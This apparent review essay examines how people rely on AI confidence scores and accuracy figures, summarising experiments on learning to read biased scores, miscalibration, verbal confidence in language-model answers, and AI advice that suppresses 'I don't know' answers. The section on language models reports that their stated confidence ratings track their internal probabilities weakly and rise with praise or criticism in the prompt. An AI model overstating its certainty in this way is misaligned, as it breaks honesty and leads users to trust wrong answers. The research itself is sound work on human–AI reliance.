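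The usual measure for such questions is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Sah and colleagues used it for human advisers, and Vodrahalli and colleagues call it the *weight of advice*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that it is the only common measure of reliance that extends to answers on a continuous scale. The switch fraction needs a definite change from one answer to another. Loconte and colleagues collected no first answers, so they can't calculate the weight of advice for individual participants.

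Even with first answers, the ratio can take extreme values. If someone first answers 46, sees a prediction of 45 and then changes their answer to 50, they have moved four points away from a prediction that was only one point below their first answer, which gives a weight of −4. A few such cases can distort an average. Researchers can avoid this by estimating, across many cases at once, how many points the answers move for each point the prediction moves.

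Loconte and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could estimate this slope for each model and verdict. Testing whether weight falls as confidence rises would also require a group that judges the same 406 accounts without the model, whose average answers would replace the assumed 55, 60 or 65.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure, even for a less ambiguous task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed studies of whether people rely on AI when they should and found that the studies still measure this in different ways. Two experiments could therefore record the same answers and reach opposite conclusions about confidence if one measured how far answers moved towards the confident predictions and the other measured how far short of them the answers stopped.

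## Learning from experience what a confidence score is worth

Participants in the lie-detection experiment had no way to discover that the model's confidence was random. Someone who uses a model every day and sees whether its predictions were right might learn how far to trust its confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (March 2026), Li and Steyvers tested how well people can do this.

### Fifty trials with four kinds of score

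The 200 participants believed they were checking an AI that looked for the most common colour among moving dots. On each of 50 trials, they watched the dots for one second, saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was correct. They learned immediately whether their judgment was right, and earned one cent if it was. In reality, every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its correctness.

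The AI was right half the time in every group. Only its confidence scores differed, and each participant saw one of four kinds.

| Scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best cut-off | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
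| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50%, trusting scores below it | 42% | 69% |

All four groups improved significantly, though an ideal participant would have been right 97% of the time. By the end, people with overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as people with standard ones. The overconfident scores misled people at first. Participants who saw them accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten.

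The standard group also had something to learn, because the scores it saw were far too cautious. With the settings Li and Steyvers used, answers shown with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. The scores were "standard" only in that 50% was the correct cutoff.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn from. Li and Steyvers counted as non-learners everyone who was right on 60% or less of the last 20 trials, which was 44% of the reversed group and under 15% of each of the others. The 44% probably includes some people who had partly learned the pattern, because a person whose true accuracy was 70% would fall at or below the cutoff about 23% of the time. Still, the reversed group, which averaged 69%, was divided. If the non-learners were right about half the time, the rest must have averaged about 84%, nearly as good as people with ordinary scores.

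### Baseline trust and attention to the scores

Li and Steyvers describe what participants learned with a straight line on the log-odds scale, the same form as the rule for an ideal reader:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the stated confidence

The log-odds of 50% are zero, so when the AI reports 50% confidence, how much a participant believes it depends only on *b*. Li and Steyvers call this *baseline trust*. The slope *w* measures how much attention the participant pays to differences between scores. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* believes the AI less when its score is higher.

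After each trial, the participant compares the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the probability they had given it, and changes both numbers:

new *b* = *b* + α × (result − belief)

new *w* = *w* + β × (result − belief) × log-odds of the stated confidence

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard psychological model of learning from surprises. The learning rates α and β set the step size, and each has one value when the AI was right and another when it was wrong.

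A typical participant in the overconfident group starts with *b* = 0.62 and *w* = 0.55. The AI gives an answer with 60% confidence (log-odds of 0.41). The participant's log-odds are 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.41 = 0.84, so they think the AI has a 70% chance of being right. The answer is wrong, which gives a surprise of −0.70. The group's average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so baseline trust (*b*) falls by 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.32, while the slope (*w*) falls by only 0.01.

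Suppose the next answer has 90% confidence and is right. After right answers the rates were 0.29 for *b* and 0.55 for *w*, so this time the slope changes most.

| | *b* | *w* | Belief in a 60% score | Belief in a 90% score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.62 | 0.55 | 70% | 86% |
| After a wrong answer at 60% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 63% | 81% |
| After a right answer at 90% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 66% | 88% |

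After two trials, the participant has a lower general opinion of the AI but pays more attention to its scores. Over all 50 trials, the overconfident group's *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose to between 2.7 and 2.9. A person who changed like this might say they trusted the AI less and still follow its highest scores more than before.

Baseline trust and the slope can change in different directions because the score affects how a result changes the slope but not how it changes baseline trust. A mistake at 90% confidence lowers both, but a mistake at 20% lowers baseline trust and raises the slope, because the low confidence was justified. A result at 50% changes only baseline trust. With a yes-or-no model like the insurance clerk's, scores for the chosen answer should never fall below 50%, so a single result never moves them in opposite directions. They can still diverge over many cases,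 but only because they change by different amounts.

The name "baseline trust" is slightly misleading, because *b* mainly measures whether people think the AI is right more or less often than its scores suggest, not whether they think it is good or bad. In the underconfident group, *b* rose from 0.57 to 2.5, although that AI was right exactly as often as the overconfident one.

The final values imply that people shown overconfident scores came to think the AI was more likely right than wrong when its score was about 66% or higher. Their cut-off had started at about 25%, and the best cut-off was 75%. The underconfident group's cut-off ended at about 29%, close to its best value of 25%. In the reversed group, the learners' slope reached −2.15, but the non-learners' slope ended at 0.01. On average, the non-learners had stopped believing the scores but had not discovered that lower scores meant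 the AI was more likely to be right.

The model predicts 75% of participants' individual answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Steyvers do not compare it with a simpler explanation, such as people raising and lowering a cut-off. Participants also did not report how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Under the model, a person who believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right accepts such answers 80% of the time. If people instead accept whatever seems more likely than not, a rising slope may be partly due to them becoming more consistent, without any change in their beliefs.

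### After a run of confident mistakes

Baseline trust in the overconfident group changed more after wrong answers than after right ones. Li and Steyvers take this as a sign that people quickly lose trust when a confident AI makes a mistake. I doubt that explanation, because the overconfident AI rarely made confident mistakes. Most of its wrong answers had scores near 50%, and only about 1.4% had scores of 80% or more. Around seven in ten participants would never have seen a wrong answer with a score that high.

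In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI is confidently wrong. Participants saw an AI answer 60 questions about invented facts, each time with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the AI had been right. For some participants, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, each with 70% to 100% confidence, before going back to normal. Their bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 for people who never saw the wrong streak. Right answers given with low confidence lowered bets less.

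Other groups saw between one and nine confident mistakes. A single mistake had no significant effect. After nine, participants judged 72% of the AI's answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% from then on, so they were learning to read the scores again. But their bets barely rose, from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. People who saw no run of confident mistakes judged 92% of the answers correctly throughout.

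Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants could bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet means a person was unsure of their own judgment, not necessarily that they had a low opinion of the AI. Betting small was also reasonable, because nobody told them that the bad run was over, and an AI that has gone wrong once without warning may do so again. Li and Steyvers' participants, by contrast, faced a bias that never changed, and they learned more about it with every trial.

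### Bad calibration without feedback

People who get no feedback rarely notice that confidence scores are too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph. Participants chose from three options, once before and once after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

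| AI's average confidence | Recognised that it was miscalibrated | Adopted the AI's suggestions | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Most people who used a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right and acted on it, so the AI helped them less.

In a second experiment, another 126 people first practised with feedback on whether each answer was right. The researchers also told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But their final accuracy did not improve, because they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before.

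That loss makes the least sense for the underconfident AI, whose predictions were better than its scores implied. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, people who worked with this AI learned to accept more of its low-scoring answers. The description may have caused the loss, because "this AI is unconfident" sounds like a criticism in a way that a run of correct answers does not. The experiment can't show whether this is so, because everyone got the feedback and the description together.

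Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study also received no feedback. They could have learned little from it except to ignore the AI's confidence labels, which were misleading on the logic puzzles nearly as often as they were helpful. On the first three puzzles, the AI's advice was right and its labels were never misleading, which may have encouraged people to take later labels at face value.

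Participants rated the AI's advice slightly more useful on the puzzles where its confidence matched its accuracy (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatch on the other puzzles. But everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and differences between the puzzles could easily produce a gap that small.

### Feedback when the errors are small

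People may not adjust even when they get feedback on every case. In one experiment by Nizri and colleagues, participants learned after each rain forecast whether it had rained. In a second experiment, 175 people acting as loan officers learned after each of 20 loans whether the borrower had repaid, and won or lost up to 10 cents depending on their decision. In both experiments, calibrating the model's probabilities made almost no difference to participants' decisions or reported trust.

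Participants had little miscalibration to notice. The uncalibrated probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans. Over 20 cases, the success rate of a model that is right 80% of the time typically varies by about 9 points by chance. By contrast, Li and Steyvers' overconfident scores were about 19 points too high on average, and their participants had 50 trials to notice this.

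Nizri and colleagues' participants did react when the probabilities were worthless. One group saw random outcomes in place of the real ones. This group reported the least trust, and its decisions followed the model significantly less than those of people who saw similar probabilities with real outcomes. So participants could detect a useless model from 20 results, but not one that was a few points off.

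### Mistakes that users can see for themselves

In the US Air Force studies, participants checked a model's labels on pictures of animals, so they could spot its mistakes without waiting for feedback. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) used 130 participants to compare two models. One gave high confidence scores whether it was right or wrong, while the other's scores matched its accuracy better. In each of ten rounds, participants had 15 seconds to check 15 pictures of cats and dogs, about three of which were mislabeled. After each round they learned how well they had done, but not which pictures they had missed.

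People performed better with the calibrated model. Their ratings of its performance and their willingness to rely on it also rose over time. The difference between the models is described as one of calibration, but sensitivity probably matters more here, because it determines whether the yellow borders mark the mistakes.

Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, analysed what the same participants wrote afterwards. Users of the calibrated model remarked more than four times as often that it was accurate when it was confident. One estimated that green labels were right about 95% of the time and yellow ones wrong about 95% of the time. Another described losing bonus money until they decided to concentrate on the yellow pictures. These comments show that some people had worked out how reliable the borders were, although counting comments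 from 130 people gives only a rough idea of how many did.

Knowing what the scores mean doesn't always lead people to rely on them. Harris and colleagues gave another 130 people a model that made five mistakes in every set of 15 pictures and marked all five in yellow. Participants completed five sets and saw their results only at the end. Many still double-checked the green pictures. One wrote that the AI was wrong only when it lacked confidence, but that they didn't trust it and had checked everything anyway. In Li and Steyvers' terms, this person had a steep slope and low baseline trust. The extra checking took little effort, since a glance is enough to tell a cat from a dog, but a clerk who investigated every claim the model rated as high-confidence would gain nothing from having the model.

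### Learning on the job

Li and Steyvers' participants learned under unusually good conditions. The AI was wrong half the time, so they saw about 25 mistakes in 50 trials. A clerk whose model was right on 95% of claims would need about 500 claims to see as many. The AI's confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.998 (or its mirror image in the reversed group). Most real models' scores separate them far less well. With such scores, the clerk would see many wrong answers with high scores and right answers with low ones, and would take longer to learn the pattern.

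Participants also had no information of their own, because the dots were uninformative. A clerk can read the claim, which could speed up learning if the clerk recognises some of the model's mistakes at once, as people did with the cats and dogs. It could also slow learning, because a clerk with a firm view of each claim may pay little attention to the score. Li and Steyvers name participants' lack of independent information as a limit of their experiment. They also note that it covered a single session, so it did not test whether people remember what they have learned a week later.

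They suggest that if people can correct for biased scores themselves, developers could worry less about calibration. I think their results support this only weakly. The overconfident scores made people less accurate in the early trials, which recalibration could have prevented. A user's correction can also become a mistake when the model changes. If the overconfident group had been switched to the standard scores, applying its learned cut-off of about 66% would have meant rejecting more than a fifth of the AI's right answers until the group adjusted.

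Real feedback is also rarely immediate. The clerk may find out whether a claim was fraudulent only months later, after forgetting the score. When several systems contribute to one result, people must also decide which one was at fault. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines this problem in a game where players take advice from one AI on attack and another on defence.

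Often the clerk never learns the outcome. Suppose the company investigates only claims that the model calls fraudulent with about 90% confidence, and 70% of them prove to be fraudulent. The clerk then knows how often a 90% score is right, but many combinations of *b* and *w* would fit that result. Perhaps all the model's scores are too high (*b* = −1.35, *w* = 1), in which case a prediction with 60% confidence has a 28% chance of being right. Or perhaps the scores are accurate near 50% and too high only above that (*b* = 0, *w* = 0.39), which would make that chance 54%. The clerk could tell which is true only from the results of claims with lower scores, which the company doesn't investigate.

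## Assistants that do many tasks and express confidence in words

The insurance clerk's model does one job and attaches a number to each prediction. The clerk may also have an assistant built on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request. The clerk might ask it whether a claim looks fraudulent, what an exclusion in a policy means, or how to word a refusal. The assistant has no single accuracy figure, because it may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

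An assistant's overall accuracy would also depend on the mix of requests each user makes. Suppose it is right on 30% of one kind of request, 60% of a second and 90% of a third. It would be right 60% of the time for someone who makes equal numbers of each, but only 39% of the time for someone whose requests are 80% the first kind and 10% each of the other two.

Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark score is a stated accuracy on those questions, which are unlikely to resemble the clerk's question about the company's own policy. Confidence is also vaguer, because the clerk usually reads "I'm fairly sure", or an answer with no expression of doubt, rather than a score such as 0.85.

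### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right on 3 of 10 grammar items, 6 of 10 travel plans and 9 of 10 questions about pictures. On each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next item right. Participants saw no stated accuracy or confidence scores.

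People whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry beliefs over from task to task. But some people rate every AI highly, which would produce this pattern even without any carry-over. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the difference fell from 3 points to 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant. That comparison probably understates carry-over, because each person changes task only twice.

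The random order of the tasks allows a better test. When the assistant had been right 60 points more often in the previous task (pictures instead of grammar), people's starting belief in the next one was about 5 points higher, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 8. Experience with one task therefore had a small effect on expectations about another. General attitudes to automation were more strongly related to starting beliefs. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher.

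Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake, since the tasks are unrelated. I think a little is reasonable. An assistant that does badly at one task may be built on a weak model, and weak models tend to do worse at other tasks too. Whether 5 points is too much depends on how strongly accuracy on one task correlates with accuracy on others in real assistants, which the experiment doesn't address.

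Within each task, the researchers compared participants with a formula for how far each result should change a belief:

change in belief = (result − current estimate) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

The result is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of results seen in the task, and the starting belief counts as much as *n*₀ cases. The researchers found *n*₀ by asking participants beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

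Suppose someone starts the grammar task believing the assistant is 70% accurate and gives that belief the weight of 10 cases (*n*₀ = 10). After the assistant gets 3 of 10 answers right, the estimate should be (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. Participants' beliefs changed only about half as much as the formula requires, which would leave this person at about 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy. Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers measured *n*₀, because people may expect a single result to sway them more than it does.

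In Yin and colleagues' first speed-dating experiment, people seemed to make the opposite mistake and gave 20 cases too much weight. But the standard for how much weight is right differs between the two experiments. Participants there had to weigh the 20 speed dates against a test on a large data set, while participants here had to weigh the results only against their own first guess.

Belief in the assistant made people delegate more, and self-confidence made them delegate less. In an analysis of both together, a 20-point increase in belief multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.5, and a 20-point increase in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.7. Biswas and colleagues call belief the main driver, but the two coefficients (1.92 and −1.54) are too uncertain to show that either matters more.

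Someone who wants as many right answers as possible should give equal weight to their belief in the assistant and their confidence in themselves, and delegate whenever the assistant is more likely to be right. Participants followed this rule only loosely. Raising belief in the assistant by 40 points and lowering self-confidence by 40 multiplies the odds of delegating by four, which would take someone from delegating a third of the time to two thirds. The same change could take someone who followed the rule exactly from never delegating to always delegating.

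### The wording and length of an answer

A user who knows an assistant's accuracy on a task still doesn't know which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge this from the text of an answer. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions.

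The researchers also computed each model's internal confidence, which participants did not see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The table compares how well the two sets of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUC of its internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

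Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that people's estimates matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' internal confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them across levels of model confidence, which probably made them harder for the models than a random sample. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right on only 55% and 50% of the full sets, and participants had no reason to expect such a hard selection.

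In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. For all three models, people believed an answer more with each step up in stated confidence, and also when the explanation was longer. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, and some answers had no explanation. People believed answers with long explanations most, although they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (an AUC of 0.54) than with none (0.57).

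The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of linking them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. Both gaps were narrower in this subset than with the usual explanations.

The better estimates did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not have a better one. A clerk who doubted an answer could still benefit by looking up the policy or asking a colleague, which the experiment did not allow.

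Words are coarser than numbers, but that explains little of the discrimination gap. Suppose a model's scores follow two bell curves with an AUC of 0.75, and the assistant uses one of three phrases depending on whether the score is low, medium or high. With well-placed boundaries, the phrases still have an AUC of about 0.72. People who read the usual explanations reached only about 0.59. Most of the loss must therefore come from wording that doesn't follow the model's confidence, or from readers missing the cues it does contain.

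Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound too sure. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### Two confidence signals from one model

The clerk could ask the assistant to rate its confidence as a number instead. But *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the number a model gives is often a poor guide to its internal confidence. The researchers had 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answer questions on ten tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On the eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, they compared this rating with the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

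Across individual questions, the correlation between the confidence a model stated and the probability it gave its answer averaged only 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The same model can therefore produce two conflicting estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct. A user might read "9 out of 10" beside an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.55, and most products would not show the second figure.

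One reason is that the ratings often bunch near the top of the scale, so sure and doubtful answers get similar ratings. The ratings of models trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, differed from the models' actual accuracy by 29 points on average, compared with 19 for models without this training.

The user's words can also change the rating. When the researchers added criticism, praise or an irrelevant remark to the request, the models reported higher confidence, but their ratings followed their internal probabilities less closely. Asking the models to report those probabilities did not significantly help. If a clerk thanks the assistant for a good answer, the thanks alone might therefore raise the rating on the next claim.

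When a language model's confidence ratings correlate only weakly with its internal probabilities, either could be wrong, since internal probabilities can be badly calibrated too. A rating can also be useful without matching those probabilities. In Cacioli's tests, some models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence ratings helped somewhat in choosing among answers in a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, which answered each question 16 times. Choosing the most common answer was 73% accurate. Accuracy rose to 75% when answers the model labeled "very confident" counted more than those it labeled "moderately confident" or "uncertain", and to 78% when answers were weighted by a confidence score from 0 to 10. So the words carried some information about which answers were correct, and the numbers seemed to carry more, though the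 two scales also weighted the answers differently.

### Advice that was nearly always wrong

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how often people do this when they have an AI to ask. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some had advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that was usually wrong on these questions. In the first four experiments they could request the advice, and in the last it appeared automatically.

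In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The first two experiments were 1a and 1b.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
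| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect appeared in every experiment, but the best-known figures come from different groups. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The "I don't know" figures come from experiment 1b, while the accuracy figures are averages over the unpaid groups in the last three experiments. The article also compares the 8% of paid participants who declined in experiment 3 with the 44% from experiment 1b, but the right comparison is the 41% in the paid group without AI.

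Unpaid participants with AI advice were about as accurate as someone who copied every AI answer would be. From experiment 1b onwards, the AI's advice came from a set of 18 answers, three for each question. Only two of them, a white uniform and a green turtle, clearly match the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so copying would be right about 11% of the time.

In Experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI, unpaid participants averaged 30 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, they averaged 76 and were right 10% of the time. This experiment had the fewest "I don't know" answers without AI, perhaps because the confidence scale gave people another way to express doubt.

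Marcoccia and colleagues varied only whether people had advice, how they received it and whether they were paid for accuracy. They don't report telling any group how inaccurate the advice was, so their results don't show what people do when they know an assistant is poor. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharya and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, where people switched to a weak AI's answers less often when they knew its accuracy. But participants had to choose an answer, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing accuracy makes people more willing to say they don't know.

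Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under the payment rule, answering pays off whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 on average. If they believed those ratings, answering was the sensible choice, and their mistake was to believe the advice. They lost about 6 cents a question on average, compared with about 1 cent for paid participants without AI.

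The researchers suggest another explanation, which is that a fluent answer makes people willing to respond when they are less certain. If so, people with AI should have declined to answer less often than equally confident people without it. The researchers could test this because Experiment 2 recorded confidence on every question.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 2, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In all three experiments with payment, paid participants with AI gave more correct answers than unpaid participants with AI, so some must have overruled the advice or answered without it.

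The questions were hard for Step 3.5 Flash but not for every model. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six questions in July 2026, all three gave the right uniform colours, hairstyle and pet. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually right. In that case, giving more answers could be an improvement.

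### Which findings from numerical scores apply

These experiments support some of the findings about numerical scores and accuracy figures, but leave several of the most important ones untested for language models.

| Finding from models with numerical signals | Evidence from language models and assistants |
| --- | --- |
| Higher confidence raises belief | Supported: "sure" raised belief more than "not sure" |
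| Confidence can raise belief without raising reliance | Untested: no experiment varied wording and compared its effects on both |
| People given no accuracy figure assume the AI is fairly good | Supported: people were confident in answers based on advice that was nearly always wrong |
| A poor record reduces the effect of stated accuracy | Untested: Biswas and colleagues showed a record but no stated accuracy |
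| People can learn to correct biased scores | Untested for confidence in words |
| Good confidence signals help most when users can do better on doubtful cases | Supported: better-matched wording improved people's estimates but not their answers |

Learning what an assistant's phrases mean should be harder than learning to read one model's scores. If "fairly sure" means right 70% of the time on policy questions, the clerk would need about 80 results to estimate that figure to within 10 points. Doing the same for three phrases on three tasks would take more than 700 results. The clerk could combine tasks to learn faster, but "fairly sure" may mean 90% on one task and 50% on another.

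The effect of stated accuracy would be easier to test. Researchers could repeat Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment with payment and tell one group that the assistant answers about one in ten such questions correctly. A second group would see only a high score on a general benchmark, and a third would see no figure. With about 210 people per group, as in experiment 3, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points in how often people decline to answer.

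If people in the first group declined about 40% of the time, as paid participants without AI did, that would suggest the others answered because they overestimated the assistant. If they answered nearly every question, a fluent answer must encourage people to respond even when they know the answer is probably wrong. The second group would show whether people rely on bad advice more when they see an accurate figure for the wrong kind of question than when they see no figure.
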